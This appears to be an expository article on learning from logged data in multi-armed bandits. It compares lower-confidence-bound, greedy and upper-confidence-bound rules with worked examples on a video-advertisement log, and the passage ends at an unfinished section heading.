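# Pessimism and optimism in learning from logged data: lower and upper confidence bounds and the length of the horizon

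## Logged data, confidence bounds and the two kinds of regret

In learning from logged data, a problem in statistics and machine learning, a learner receives records of past decisions it did not choose, along with their results, and must then make decisions of the same kind. If the learner keeps collecting results as it acts, researchers call the problem offline-to-online learning. The records are the offline part and the rounds of acting are the online part. The problem arises in advertising, clinical trials, pricing and recommendation. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system whose operators have past data on what users liked and want to use it to improve the next version.

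Logged data usually cover options unevenly. People repeat what seemed to work, so a few options have long records and the rest have almost none. An average over four results is less reliable than an average over four hundred, and two opposite principles for handling this difference in reliability dominate the literature. Pessimism means rating each option by the lowest value that the data leave plausible, then choosing the option with the highest rating. Optimism means doing the same with the highest plausible value. The calculations differ only in whether a margin for uncertainty is subtracted from or added to each estimate, but they can lead to quite different choices from the same data.

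### The bandit model

Suppose a company shows each visitor to its website one of three short video advertisements. It scores each showing by the share of the video watched, from 0 for an instant skip to 1 for watching to the end. Last year the marketing department favoured one video and showed it 400 times. It showed the second 25 times and the third, which was added late, only 4 times. Their average scores are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50 respectively. A program must now choose which video to show each new visitor.

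The standard model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gambler facing a row of slot machines, each with its own payout rate. The learner has K options, called arms. Arm i gives a random reward with a fixed mean μ_i, which the learner does not know. In each round the learner chooses one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its choices do not change the arms or the next visitor, a large simplification that keeps the mathematics short.

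The logged data are the rewards on file before the learner starts: m_i records for arm i and m in total, here 400, 25 and 4, so 429. The logging policy is the rule that produced them, in this case the habits of the marketing department. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, treat it as a policy that plays arm i with probability m_i/m, so that its average reward is

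μ_0 = (m_1/m) μ_1 + … + (m_K/m) μ_K.

Arm 1 accounted for 93 percent of the showings, so μ_0 cannot differ from μ_1 by more than 0.07, however good or bad the other two videos are. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds in which the learner acts after receiving the log. It may be 1, if the company has a single slot to fill, or many thousands. The learner may or may not know T in advance.

This description assumes that each arm's rewards follow the same distribution before and after the handover, and that the number of records per arm does not depend on the rewards. Chandak and colleagues, like Sentenac and colleagues, assume that these numbers were fixed in advance. Real marketing departments drop a video after a bad first week. The averages then tend to be too low, because a video with early bad luck is not shown again and its score is never corrected. Chen and colleagues list inequalities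 by Azuma and Freedman that cover data gathered step by step.

### How far to trust an average

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average is far from the true mean. If n independent rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ, the probability that their average exceeds μ by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for the probability that the average falls below μ by ε or more.

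To get a confidence bound out of this, fix a small failure probability δ and divide it equally among the K arms. Each arm then has an allowance of δ/K. Setting exp(−2m_i ε²) equal to δ/K and solving for ε gives the radius for arm i:

ε_i = √( log(K/δ) / (2m_i) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. The chance that at least one of several mishaps occurs is no larger than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies at or below its observed average plus its radius. The same argument run downwards shows that, again with probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean lies at or above the average minus the radius. These are two separate guarantees. Anyone who needs both at once can accept a failure probability of 2δ, or put 2K in place of K inside the logarithm, as Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline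 Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, do.

The number of records affects the radius far more than the choice of δ. A hundred times as many records shrink the radius to a tenth, while lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 widens it by only about a quarter when there are three arms. This weak dependence on δ helps a learner that keeps acting, because its bounds have to hold in every round and the union bound must then cover rounds as well as arms. Sentenac and colleagues mention δ = 1/T² as a typical setting, with which T enters the radius only through the logarithm.

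The formula depends on the rewards lying between 0 and 1. For rewards with noise as spread out as a standard normal distribution, the radius is √(2 log(K/δ)/m_i), exactly twice as wide. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this wider radius. Sentenac and colleagues state their model for the noisier class but print the narrower radius, which strictly fits only the bounded case. Hoeffding's inequality also does not use the variance, so a video that everyone watches for almost exactly 60 percent of its length gets the same radius as one that people either skip or finish. Chen and colleagues recommend Bernstein-type inequalities when the true variance is small, because these use the variance and give tighter bounds.

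### Three rules, one log

The greedy rule is to choose the arm with the highest observed average. The LCB rule, short for lower confidence bound, is to choose the arm whose average minus radius is highest. The UCB rule, for upper confidence bound, is to choose the arm whose average plus radius is highest. With K = 3 and δ = 0.05, the company's log gives these figures:

| Arm | Records | Average | Radius | Lower bound | Upper bound |
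|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.528 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.286 | 0.414 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.715 | −0.215 | 1.215 |

LCB picks arm 1, greedy picks arm 2 and UCB picks arm 3. Arm 3's upper bound of 1.215 is higher than any video can score, but UCB would still pick arm 3 if the bound were capped at 1, because arm 2's upper bound is only 0.986.

Arm 3 has the lowest average of the three, and UCB picks it only because there is so little data on it. The argument for this choice is that either the video turns out to be good, or its upper bound drops and the learner switches to another arm. Two instant skips in a row would lower that bound to about 0.92, which is below arm 2's. Five more showings with an average of 0.5 would also bring it below arm 2's. Whether the information is worth the reward lost in getting it depends on how many rounds remain to use it.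 The advantage of the LCB rule is that a few lucky results are not enough for an arm to be chosen.

Xiao and colleagues put all three rules into one family, which scores each arm by its average plus c/√m_i, for some number c, and chooses the arm with the highest score. Zero gives the greedy rule, a negative c gives pessimism and a positive c gives optimism. In the example, δ = 0.05 corresponds to c = −1.43 for LCB and +1.43 for UCB. Arm 1 wins for any c below about −0.67, arm 3 for any c above about 0.67, and arm 2 in between, so the disagreement does not depend on the exact constant. This is reassuring because experimenters often tune the constant instead of deriving it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), which uses the three rules as baselines, sets c = 1 for UCB because that value performed best. That setting also selects arm 3 on the company's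 log.

The radius is undefined for an arm with no records, because computing it would mean dividing by zero, so the arm's bounds have to be set by convention. Rashidinejad and colleagues give the arm an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, which in practice makes the LCB rule avoid it. Chen and colleagues treat its upper bound as infinite, so their UCB learner starts by trying every such arm once.

The three rules disagree only because the counts are unequal. If the marketing department had shown each video 143 times, for the same total of 429, every arm would have a radius of 0.120. Shifting every average by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so all three rules would choose the arm with the highest average.

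### Regret against the best arm and against the logging policy

Regret is the reward a learner loses by comparison with some standard, and the literature on logged data uses two standards. Write μ* for the highest of the true means and I(t) for the arm the learner plays in round t. Regret against the best arm is

R(T) = T μ* − (μ_I(1) + … + μ_I(T)),

the loss compared with always playing the arm that is truly best. Regret against the logging policy puts μ_0 in place of μ*:

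R_log(T) = T μ_0 − (μ_I(1) + … + μ_I(T)).

The second kind of regret compares the learner with the logging policy, and it is negative whenever the learner does better. Both kinds are calculated from the true means of the chosen arms rather than the rewards received, so lucky rewards don't count as good performance. Sentenac and colleagues give a practical reason for using the second kind, which is that the logging policy is often what an organisation currently does, and a replacement that performs worse is hard to defend.

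The true means are unknown, so each row below gives a possible set of them, with every value within its confidence bounds from the company's log. The entries show the regret from playing an arm for one round, first against the best arm and then against the logging policy.

| True means of arms 1, 2, 3 | μ_0 | Arm 1 (LCB's pick) | Arm 2 (greedy's pick) | Arm 3 (UCB's pick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.592 | 0 / −0.008 | 0.10 / 0.092 | 0.20 / 0.192 |
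| 0.60, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.601 | 0.05 / 0.001 | 0 / −0.049 | 0.25 / 0.201 |
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.596 | 0.20 / −0.004 | 0.30 / 0.096 | 0 / −0.204 |

Each rule is right in one row of the table. Arm 1 never does noticeably worse than the logging policy, because that policy mostly chose arm 1. But arm 1 can fall 0.20 short of the best arm, and a learner that kept choosing it would lose that much in every round. Arm 3 can do much better than the logging policy or about that much worse.

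In each row of the table, the gap between the two regrets is the same for every arm. In general, R(T) and R_log(T) differ by T(μ* − μ_0), which the learner cannot influence, so an algorithm that does better than another on a given problem by one measure also does better by the other, and by the same amount. The two measures can favor different algorithms when the goal is a guarantee across many possible problems, because the worst problem for one measure need not be the worst for the other. For arm 1, the largest loss in the table is 0.20 against the best arm and 0.001 against the logging policy.

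### Rich and sparse logs

Coverage is how well the logged data represent the arms that the learner is compared against. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it with a coverage ratio, C*, where larger values mean worse coverage. In a bandit, C* is one divided by the share of the data that comes from the best arm. It is 1 if the log comes from an expert who always played the best arm, and K if the records are spread evenly over K arms.

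The coverage ratio C* of the company's log depends on which arm is best. If arm 1 is best, C* is 429/400, or about 1.07, which is close to the ratio for an expert's log. If arm 2 is best, it is about 17, and if arm 3 is best, about 107. So when researchers call a log rich or sparse in this setting, they mean the number of records on the good arms, not the total. Another 10,000 showings of arm 1 would not narrow the radius of arm 3, and if arm 3 were the best video, they would raise C* to about 2,600. Because the best arm is unknown, the learner cannot determine how rich its log is.

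### Where the two principles came from

Optimism developed in bandit theory, where the learner traditionally starts with no data. Chen and colleagues trace the bandit problem to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and credit the statistician Herbert Robbins with popularizing both the problem and the notion of regret from the 1950s. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proposed upper confidence bounds in 1985. The early guarantees applied as the number of rounds approached infinity, and work from about 2002 onwards provided guarantees for a finite number of rounds.

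Pessimism has more scattered origins than optimism. Sentenac and colleagues point to robust optimization, a branch of operations research that plans for the worst case among all plausible conditions and has long been used in inventory and pricing problems. The idea reached machine learning through offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. Standard methods failed there because they overestimated options that the data barely covered, and then chose them. Early theory dealt with this by requiring the data to cover every policy the learner might consider, which real logs seldom do. Around 2020 and 2021, several groups, including Rashidinejad and colleagues, showed that a pessimistic learner needs good coverage only of the one policy it is trying to match.

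## Choosing by the lower confidence bound

### Why the highest average disappoints

An arm's observed average is an unbiased estimate of its true mean, so the errors would cancel over many logs of the same size. The highest of several averages, however, tends to overestimate the mean of its arm. Suppose two arms have the same true mean, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The higher estimate is too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so the chosen arm looks better than it is in three cases out of four. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that choosing the highest estimate causes it even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

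*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero. The average overestimate depends on the number of options. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, it is 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten it is 1.54.

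The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. If three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the figure of 0.54, replacing the 0.22 in the original article, which resulted from a simulation error.

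Choosing the highest average is still reasonable when all the estimates are equally noisy. If the options are equally good, the chosen one's average tends to be too high, but no other choice would have been better. The greedy rule becomes harmful when some options have far fewer records than others. Suppose rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a log holds 400 records of one arm and 4 of another with the same true mean. The greedy rule picks each arm half the time. When it picks the arm with 400 records, that arm's average is too high by 0.002 on average. When it picks the arm with 4, the average is too high by 0.20. If the true mean of the arm with 4 records were 0.1 lower, the greedy rule would still pick it 35 percent of the time. With the same 404 records split evenly, it would make that mistake about 2 percent of the time.

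Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker states beforehand which values are likely, then moves each estimate towards that expectation, moving noisier estimates further. Choosing by the adjusted estimates removes the average disappointment if the stated probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities are supposed to come from. The LCB rule doesn't need these probabilities. It also lowers every average, whereas a Bayesian adjustment raises a very poor average that rests on few records, since it may reflect bad luck.

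### One lucky record

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit in which the greedy rule fails on a log that looks nearly ideal. The best arm always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1/4 lower. If one of these arms has a single record, it has a one in four chance of showing an average of 1, which beats 1/2. Suppose the log has 950 records of the best arm and one record of each of 50 others. The chance that none of those 50 records is a 1 is less than one in a million, so the greedy rule almost certainly picks a bad arm, although 95 percent of the data come from the best one.

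More data would help only if it included more records of the same arms. In their formal result, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the number of arms to the cube of the number of records, so that most of the bad arms have no record and hardly any have more than one. The greedy rule's expected loss then stays above a fixed amount for every log of 500 records or more, even with over 90 percent of the records on the best arm. Chen and colleagues give an example with only two arms. The arms have means of 1 and 0 with standard normal noise, and the second arm has exactly one record however long the log is. They show that the greedy rule's expected loss is at least 0.075. As the log grows, the loss approaches 0.16, the chance that a single standard normal draw exceeds 1. Both examples depend on some arms staying almost unrecorded. With a fixed set of arms whose counts all kept growing, the greedy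 rule would eventually choose the best arm.

LCB chooses the best arm in the 51-arm log. At δ = 0.05, that arm has a radius of 0.060 and a lower bound of 0.440. A bad arm whose only record is a 1 has a radius of 1.86 and a lower bound of −0.86. A bad arm would need at least 12 records to overtake the best one. If it had exactly 12, all of them would have to be 1s, which has a probability of one in 17 million.

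### The guarantee and its proof

Write a_i for the observed average of arm i, with ε_i its radius as before. Let "best" mark the arm with the highest true mean and "pick" the arm that LCB chooses. As long as the confidence bounds hold,

μ_best ≤ a_best + ε_best = (a_best − ε_best) + 2ε_best

≤ (a_pick − ε_pick) + 2ε_best

≤ μ_pick + 2ε_best.

The first line uses the upper bound on the best arm. The second holds because LCB picks the arm with the highest lower bound, and the third uses the lower bound on that arm. So LCB loses at most 2ε_best per round, twice the confidence radius of the best arm. The proof uses all K lower bounds, because LCB could pick any arm, but only one upper bound. The bound on the loss therefore fails with probability at most δ + δ/K.

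The radius of the picked arm no longer appears in the bound, which is why the rule subtracts it. The same steps show that the greedy rule loses at most ε_best + ε_pick, and ε_pick is very large in the failure case.

The same proof works for any arm j, not only the best one, so LCB's pick falls short of arm j by at most 2ε_j. If the best arm has 3 records and the second best has 3,000, LCB may miss the best arm, but it will do nearly as well as the second best or better. On the video company's log, LCB's pick falls short of arm 1 by at most 0.14, while the bound for arm 3 exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee.

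Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a more general form of the argument. If every policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, then the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its estimate, however large the gaps are for other policies. Hoeffding's radius gives one such estimate, and any tighter bound that still holds would improve the guarantee.

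### Coverage and the rate

The guarantee depends on the log almost entirely through the number of records of the best arm. Write N for the total number of records, as the papers on this result do. By the definition of the coverage ratio C*, the best arm has N/C* of them, and the bound becomes

2ε_best = √( 2 C* log(K/δ) / N ).

Apart from constants and the logarithm, this is √(C*/N). The table gives the bound for 10,000 records, ten arms and δ = 0.05.

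| Best arm's share of the log | Its records | C* | LCB loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 1.1 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.103 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.326 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.03 (empty) |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | no bound |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. Here the bound falls below 1 once the best arm has 11 records, and reaches 0.1 at about 1,060. The number of arms matters much less. With 1,000 arms instead of ten, the 0.103 in the third row would rise to 0.141.

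The result in the last row comes from a gap in the log, not a flaw in LCB. Two worlds that differ only in the mean of an unrecorded arm produce identical logs, so no rule can determine from the log whether that arm is the best or the worst. The guarantees relative to the recorded arms still hold.

Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the arm in each record is also random. The best arm's count can then fall below N/C*, but it falls below half of that with probability at most exp(−N/(8C*)). Allowing for this raises the bound to 2√(C* log(2K/δ)/N). Chen and colleagues assume standard normal noise in the rewards and get 4√(C* log(4K/δ)/N). The algorithm needs only averages and counts, so it can be run without knowing the C* in these guarantees.

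For C* of 2 or more, no method can improve on √(C*/N) by more than constants and logarithms. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this with two arms. The first has a mean of 1/2, and the second has only N/C* of the records and a mean slightly above or slightly below 1/2. N/C* coin flips are too few to detect a difference much smaller than √(C*/N), so every method has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong arm in at least one of the two cases. LCB is therefore minimax optimal, up to a logarithm, among problems with a given C* in this range. Without the restriction to a given C*, the best arm may have hardly any records, and LCB, greedy and UCB then do equally well in the worst case.

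### When the most-played arm is the better choice

When each record has a probability q > 1/2 of coming from the best arm, so that C* is below 2, picking the arm with the most records and ignoring the rewards is a much faster method than LCB. This is a simple kind of imitation learning, which means copying whoever produced the data. It can fail only if the best arm ends up with half of the records or fewer, and the chance of that is at most (4q(1 − q))^(N/2). For q = 2/3, this bound is 0.3 percent at 100 records and less than one in a trillion at 500. With two arms and δ = 1/500, LCB's guarantee at 500 records still allows a loss of up to 0.30.

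A guarantee can be looser than the actual performance, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that LCB is slower. Rashidinejad and colleagues settle the question by varying L in a penalty of √(L/m_i) for arm i. At L = 0 this is the greedy rule, and as L grows the counts outweigh the averages until the rule always picks the most-played arm. They use a pair of two-armed bandits to show that no L between these extremes is optimal for every log.

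In the first bandit, the best arm supplies two thirds of the data and always gives a reward of 1/2. The other arm gives a reward of 1 slightly less than half the time, but sometimes its average reward in the data is high enough to overcome its penalty, and the lower confidence bound rule chooses it. The rule's expected loss is therefore at least of order exp(−32L) times a factor that shrinks only slowly with N. To match the exponentially small error of choosing the most-played arm, L would have to grow like a power of N.

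In the second bandit, only a sixth of the data comes from the best arm, so a large penalty can keep LCB from choosing it. The expected loss is at least of order √(L/N), so if L grows like a power of N, the loss shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. With 600 records, the best arm has about 100 and the other about 500. At the usual penalty for δ = 1/N, where L is about 3.9, LCB prefers the worse arm unless the best arm's average is at least 0.11 higher. At L = 100, it would have to be at least 0.55 higher.

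How much this matters depends on what the user knows about the log. Someone who has good reason to think that the logging policy was right most of the time can copy it and do very well. Without that knowledge, copying is risky. If the best arm has 49 percent of the records and another has 51, the most-played rule becomes more likely to choose the wrong arm as the log grows, and the user can't detect the mistake from the counts. LCB with its usual penalty is safer. Its loss shrinks more slowly than that of copying on logs from experts, but still roughly as 1/√N.

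### Contexts

The video company may know whether a visitor is using a phone or a computer, and the best video may differ between the two. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees one of S contexts at the start of each round and then chooses an arm. LCB computes an average and a radius for every pair of context and arm, and picks the arm with the highest lower bound in the current context.

With more than one context, the coverage ratio C* is the largest value of p(s)/q(s) over all contexts s, where p(s) is the probability of context s in future rounds and q(s) is the share of the log in which s occurs together with its best arm. With a single context, p(s) is 1 and this reduces to the earlier definition.

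Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that LCB's expected loss per round is at most of order

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

leaving out logarithms. They also prove that with two or more contexts no method can do better than this, whatever the value of C*. LCB is thus optimal over the whole range, including the logs from near-experts on which it falls behind in the plain bandit.

LCB is optimal again in the harder problem with several contexts because no method can achieve the exponentially fast rate there. With one context, a best arm that is chosen most of the time is almost certain to appear in the log. With several, some contexts may be rare. A context with probability 1/N has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a log of N records drawn with the same frequencies, and any method then has to guess which arm is best. A wrong guess lowers expected reward by at most 1/N, but with S such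 contexts the total loss can reach the order of S/N.

Picking the most-played arm in each context can do far worse than that. Suppose 80 percent of future visitors use a phone and 20 percent a computer. In 64 percent of the log's records, a phone user was shown the best video for phones. In 16 percent, a computer user was shown the best video for computers, and in the remaining 20 percent, a computer user was shown a worse video. C* is 1.25, and 80 percent of the records are correct decisions. But computer users were shown the worse video more often than the best one, so this rule chooses it for a fifth of all future visitors, however long the log becomes. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any C* between 1 and 2 there are problems where the loss never falls below C* − 1.

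This failure depends on computer users making up a larger share of the log (36 percent) than of future visitors (20 percent). If each context were as frequent in the log as in the future, a C* below 2 would mean that the best arm had a majority in every context, and the most-played rule would go wrong mainly in rare contexts. So the case against copying an expert context by context is strongest where the log over-represents the situations in which the expert errs.

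The rate has C* − 1, where the plain bandit has C*, because only some contexts produce errors of the slow 1/√N kind. In a reasonably common context where the best arm has at least ten times as many records as all the others together, its penalty is so much smaller than theirs that LCB picks it almost every time, even if the arms are close in value. The slow errors come only from contexts where the other arms have a larger share of the records. Such contexts can account for a fraction of at most about 10(C* − 1) of future rounds, because the log has a fixed number of records, which limits how many can be wrong decisions. With 100 contexts and 100,000 records, the formula without its constants gives 0.001 for a perfect expert's log, 0.011 at C* = 1.1 and 0.033 at C* = 2.

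Those constants are large. The proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues uses a penalty of √(2000 log(2SK/δ)/m), where m is the number of records for the pair. With 100 contexts, ten arms and δ = 1/100,000, an arm needs about 38,000 records in a single context before its penalty falls below 1. The example log averages 1,000 records per context. Given two arms with 500 and 400 records, this version of LCB would pick the one with 500 whatever their rewards, so at this size it behaves much like the most-played rule. The theorem describes how the loss scales for very large logs. Applying the short proof to each context with an ordinary radius gives √(SC*/N) + S/N, a bound that is weaker for logs from near-experts but has modest constants.

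C* is a crude summary of a log, since it takes the worst ratio over all contexts. Li and colleagues instead derive a bound that, apart from a logarithmic factor, is 1/√N times the sum of p(s)/√q(s) over all contexts. In their example, all S contexts are equally likely. Each context's best arm makes up 1/S of the log, except in one neglected context, where it makes up 1/S³. With 100 contexts, C* is 10,000 and the bound based on it is about 1,000/√N, while the sum gives about 20/√N. The smaller figure is more sensible because the neglected context concerns only one visitor in a hundred, but it applies only once the log is long enough to include that context's best arm, which here takes millions of records. For a perfect expert's log, the bound based on C* is better, because it achieves the fast S/N rate and the sum does not.

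Separate averages for each context and arm become useless when there are more such pairs than records. A common solution is to assume that the mean reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the context and arm, so that every record helps to estimate the same d weights. Li and colleagues apply pessimism in this setting by rating each policy by its worst value over all the weight vectors that are plausible given the data. They compare different shapes for this set of vectors. A ball, after suitable rescaling, limits the total error over all directions, while a box limits the error in each direction separately. If every pair of context and arm has its own weight, the box reduces to the ordinary LCB rule. The box's guarantee is never worse than the ball's and can be better by a factor of √d, which is 10 for the hundred features in their simulations. However, rotating the feature coordinates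 can change the box's guarantee by up to the same factor, and Li and colleagues leave open how to find a good rotation.

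## Is pessimism the right rule for a single decision?

Suppose the video company has one slot to fill and will never use the result. Xiao and colleagues found that even for a single decision, LCB has no advantage over the greedy rule or UCB by the usual worst-case standard. Optimism still looks pointless here, because a learner that acts once has no reason to explore. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the standard account, in which optimism encourages exploration and pessimism keeps the learner close to what the data cover. LCB also has a guarantee that depends only on the records of the best arm.

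### What the worst case can settle

The result covers the rules that score each arm by its average plus c/√m_i. It concerns a rule's largest expected loss over all possible means between 0 and 1, with the number of records for each arm fixed. No rule of any kind can keep this loss below a constant times 1/√m_min, where m_min is the smallest number of records that any arm has. As with the limit on LCB's rate at a given C*, this is because a few records are not enough to tell whether an arm is slightly better or slightly worse than the others.

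The rules in the family come close to this limit. When the confidence bounds hold, every average lies within one radius of its true mean. A score adds or subtracts at most one more radius, so it lies within two radii of the true mean. The arm with the highest score therefore falls short of the best arm by at most four times the largest radius. This holds whatever the sign of c, so LCB, greedy, UCB and everything between them have the smallest possible worst-case loss, up to a constant and a logarithm. The same is true of a rule that is optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others.

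For the company's log, four times the largest radius is 2.86, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants that the theorem leaves out also matter. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, study exact worst-case losses for two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. If both arms have the same number of records, the greedy rule with random tie-breaking is exactly optimal, a result they credit to earlier work. Nobody has a general formula for unequal numbers, so they compute the best rule numerically by letting a decision maker play repeatedly against an opponent who sets the means. With 10 and 110 records, the greedy rule's worst expected loss is 0.035, and the smallest that any rule can achieve is about 0.028. With 100 and 200 records, the figures are 0.0109 and 0.0104.

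LCB does much worse by this measure. With δ = 0.05 and true success rates of 0.30 for the arm with 10 records and 0.03 for the arm with 110, LCB picks the worse arm 64 percent of the time. Its expected loss is 0.17, about five times the greedy rule's worst expected loss. UCB has the same worst case as LCB, because relabelling successes as failures turns the mistakes of one rule into those of the other. A smaller penalty or bonus would bring both closer to the greedy rule.

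Guggenberger and Huang give a formula for the case where one of the two arms has no records. The best rule picks the recorded arm with a probability equal to its observed success rate, so an arm that succeeded in 60 percent of its trials has a 60 percent chance of being picked. If the arm's true success rate is q, the rule picks it with probability q on average. When the unrecorded arm is better, picking the recorded one loses at most 1 − q. When the unrecorded arm is worse, the rule picks it with probability 1 − q and loses at most q. Either way, the expected loss is at most q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1/4. A rule that always picks the same arm can lose almost 1, whichever arm it picks, and LCB always picks the recorded arm here.

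Worst cases are a questionable guide, however. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that worst-case results often rely on extreme problems that seem implausible in practice. A company that knows something about its log will want to know which rule suits logs like its own.

### Which logs suit which rule

Xiao and colleagues bound the expected loss of each rule separately. In these bounds, ε_i is the radius of arm i and gap_i is how far its mean falls below the best mean. Each rule's expected loss is at most the minimum over arms i of its expression below, plus a small allowance for the chance that the confidence bounds fail.

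| Rule | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| LCB | gap_i + 2ε_i |
| Greedy | gap_i + ε_i + the largest radius among arms worse than i |
| UCB | gap_i + twice the largest radius among arms worse than i |

LCB needs one good arm with many records, while UCB needs many records for every arm worse than some good arm, which may itself have hardly any. UCB loses at most twice the radius of the arm it picks, so it can lose a lot only by picking a bad arm with few records. For any arm i, the greedy bound is the average of the other two, so it is never smaller than the smaller of them.

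The rule with the smaller bound on its loss in this table doesn't always make the better choice. If the company's three videos have true means of 0.60, 0.42 and 0.80, the bound is 0.34 for LCB, which comes from the first video, and 0.38 for UCB, which comes from the second, the worst of the three. On the actual log, LCB picks the first video and loses 0.20, while UCB picks the third and loses nothing.

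Xiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations with 100 arms, whose means fell from 1 in steps of 0.01, and standard normal noise. They repeated each design 500 times. In the first two logging patterns, one arm received 30 percent of the records and the other 99 shared the rest equally. That arm was the best in one pattern and the tenth best in the other, and LCB did best in both. In the third pattern, the log rarely included the best arm, and in the fourth it rarely included the ten best. Both logs covered the remaining arms evenly, and UCB did best in both.

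The four patterns were designed to show that each rule can win, but the size of the possible loss differs between them. If the log almost omits the best arm, a pessimist with enough data on the others can pick the second best and lose only 0.01. If it almost omits the ten best, the pessimist loses 0.10 by picking the eleventh. An optimist who picks an arbitrary arm with few records can lose far more than 0.10.

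Xiao and colleagues compared the rules on problems with two arms. They gave the arms 10 and 5 records, then 100 and 10, and varied the difference between the arms' means from −1 to 1. LCB was best on half of the problems and UCB on the other half, because LCB always favours the arm with more records more than greedy does, and UCB always favours the arm with fewer. One of them therefore favours the better arm, whichever it is. Greedy is never the best, but its average loss is the lowest. The table shows this for 100 and 10 records, standard normal noise, δ = 0.05 and a difference of 0.3 between the means.

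| Rule | Chance of error if the arm with 100 records is better | Chance of error if the arm with 10 records is better | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0.4% | 81% | 0.12 |
| Greedy | 18% | 18% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 81% | 0.4% | 0.12 |

Counting the problems on which a rule does best can thus be misleading, and Xiao and colleagues' main argument for preferring LCB when there are many arms is such a count. In their argument, r of the K arms, chosen at random, have unlimited records, and each of the others has one. LCB then has a smaller bound on its loss than UCB unless the r chosen arms are exactly the r worst. With ten arms and five of them chosen, the chance of that is 1 in 252. In simulations with a random half or quarter of the arms well covered, the share of problems on which LCB did best rose quickly towards 1 as the number of arms grew.

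This argument is biased towards LCB in one respect. Its bounds come from comparing the best recorded arm with the worst unrecorded one, but UCB doesn't tend to pick the worst. With one noisy record per arm, its choice among the unrecorded arms is close to random. The best of r recorded arms beats a randomly chosen other arm with probability r/(r + 1), which is 98 percent for 50 recorded arms. With a single recorded arm, the probability is only 50 percent, however many arms there are, whereas comparing it with the worst unrecorded arm gives LCB a 99 percent chance of winning among 100 arms.

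The other important assumption is that good and bad arms are equally likely to have records. A random half of 100 arms almost always includes a very good one, so there is little to gain by choosing an arm without records. The case for LCB is stronger if the log comes from people who chose well, but LCB can be the worse choice if the log covers old products and the unrecorded arms are their improved successors.

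### No rule is near-optimal on every problem

Lai and Robbins showed how an algorithm can approach the best achievable performance on every bandit problem as it keeps acting over more rounds. Xiao and colleagues prove that no comparable algorithm exists for a single decision. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest expected loss achieved by any rule whose worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the minimum.

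The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two arms, where arm 1 is better in one and arm 2 in the other. A rule that picks arm 1 unless arm 2 leads by some margin does extremely well on the problem where arm 1 is better. If the margin is modest, the rule's worst-case loss also stays near the minimum, so it counts towards the benchmark. The same holds on the other problem for a rule that favours arm 2, but a single rule can't favour both arms. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about telling two hypotheses apart, every rule does at least as badly as greedy on one of the two problems, and greedy's loss there exceeds the benchmark by a factor that grows exponentially with √m_min.

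The factor is huge because both losses are tiny. With 100 records per arm and means of 1 and 0, the values in the proof, greedy picks the wrong arm about 8 times in ten trillion. When arm 1 is better, a rule that picks arm 1 unless arm 2 leads by more than 0.2 is wrong about once in 10^17, or roughly 70,000 times less often, but no user would notice the difference. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a well-defined standard for choosing among reasonable algorithms. The theorem rules out one candidate standard, but the simulations are better evidence that the choice of rule matters in practice.

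### A criterion that selects LCB

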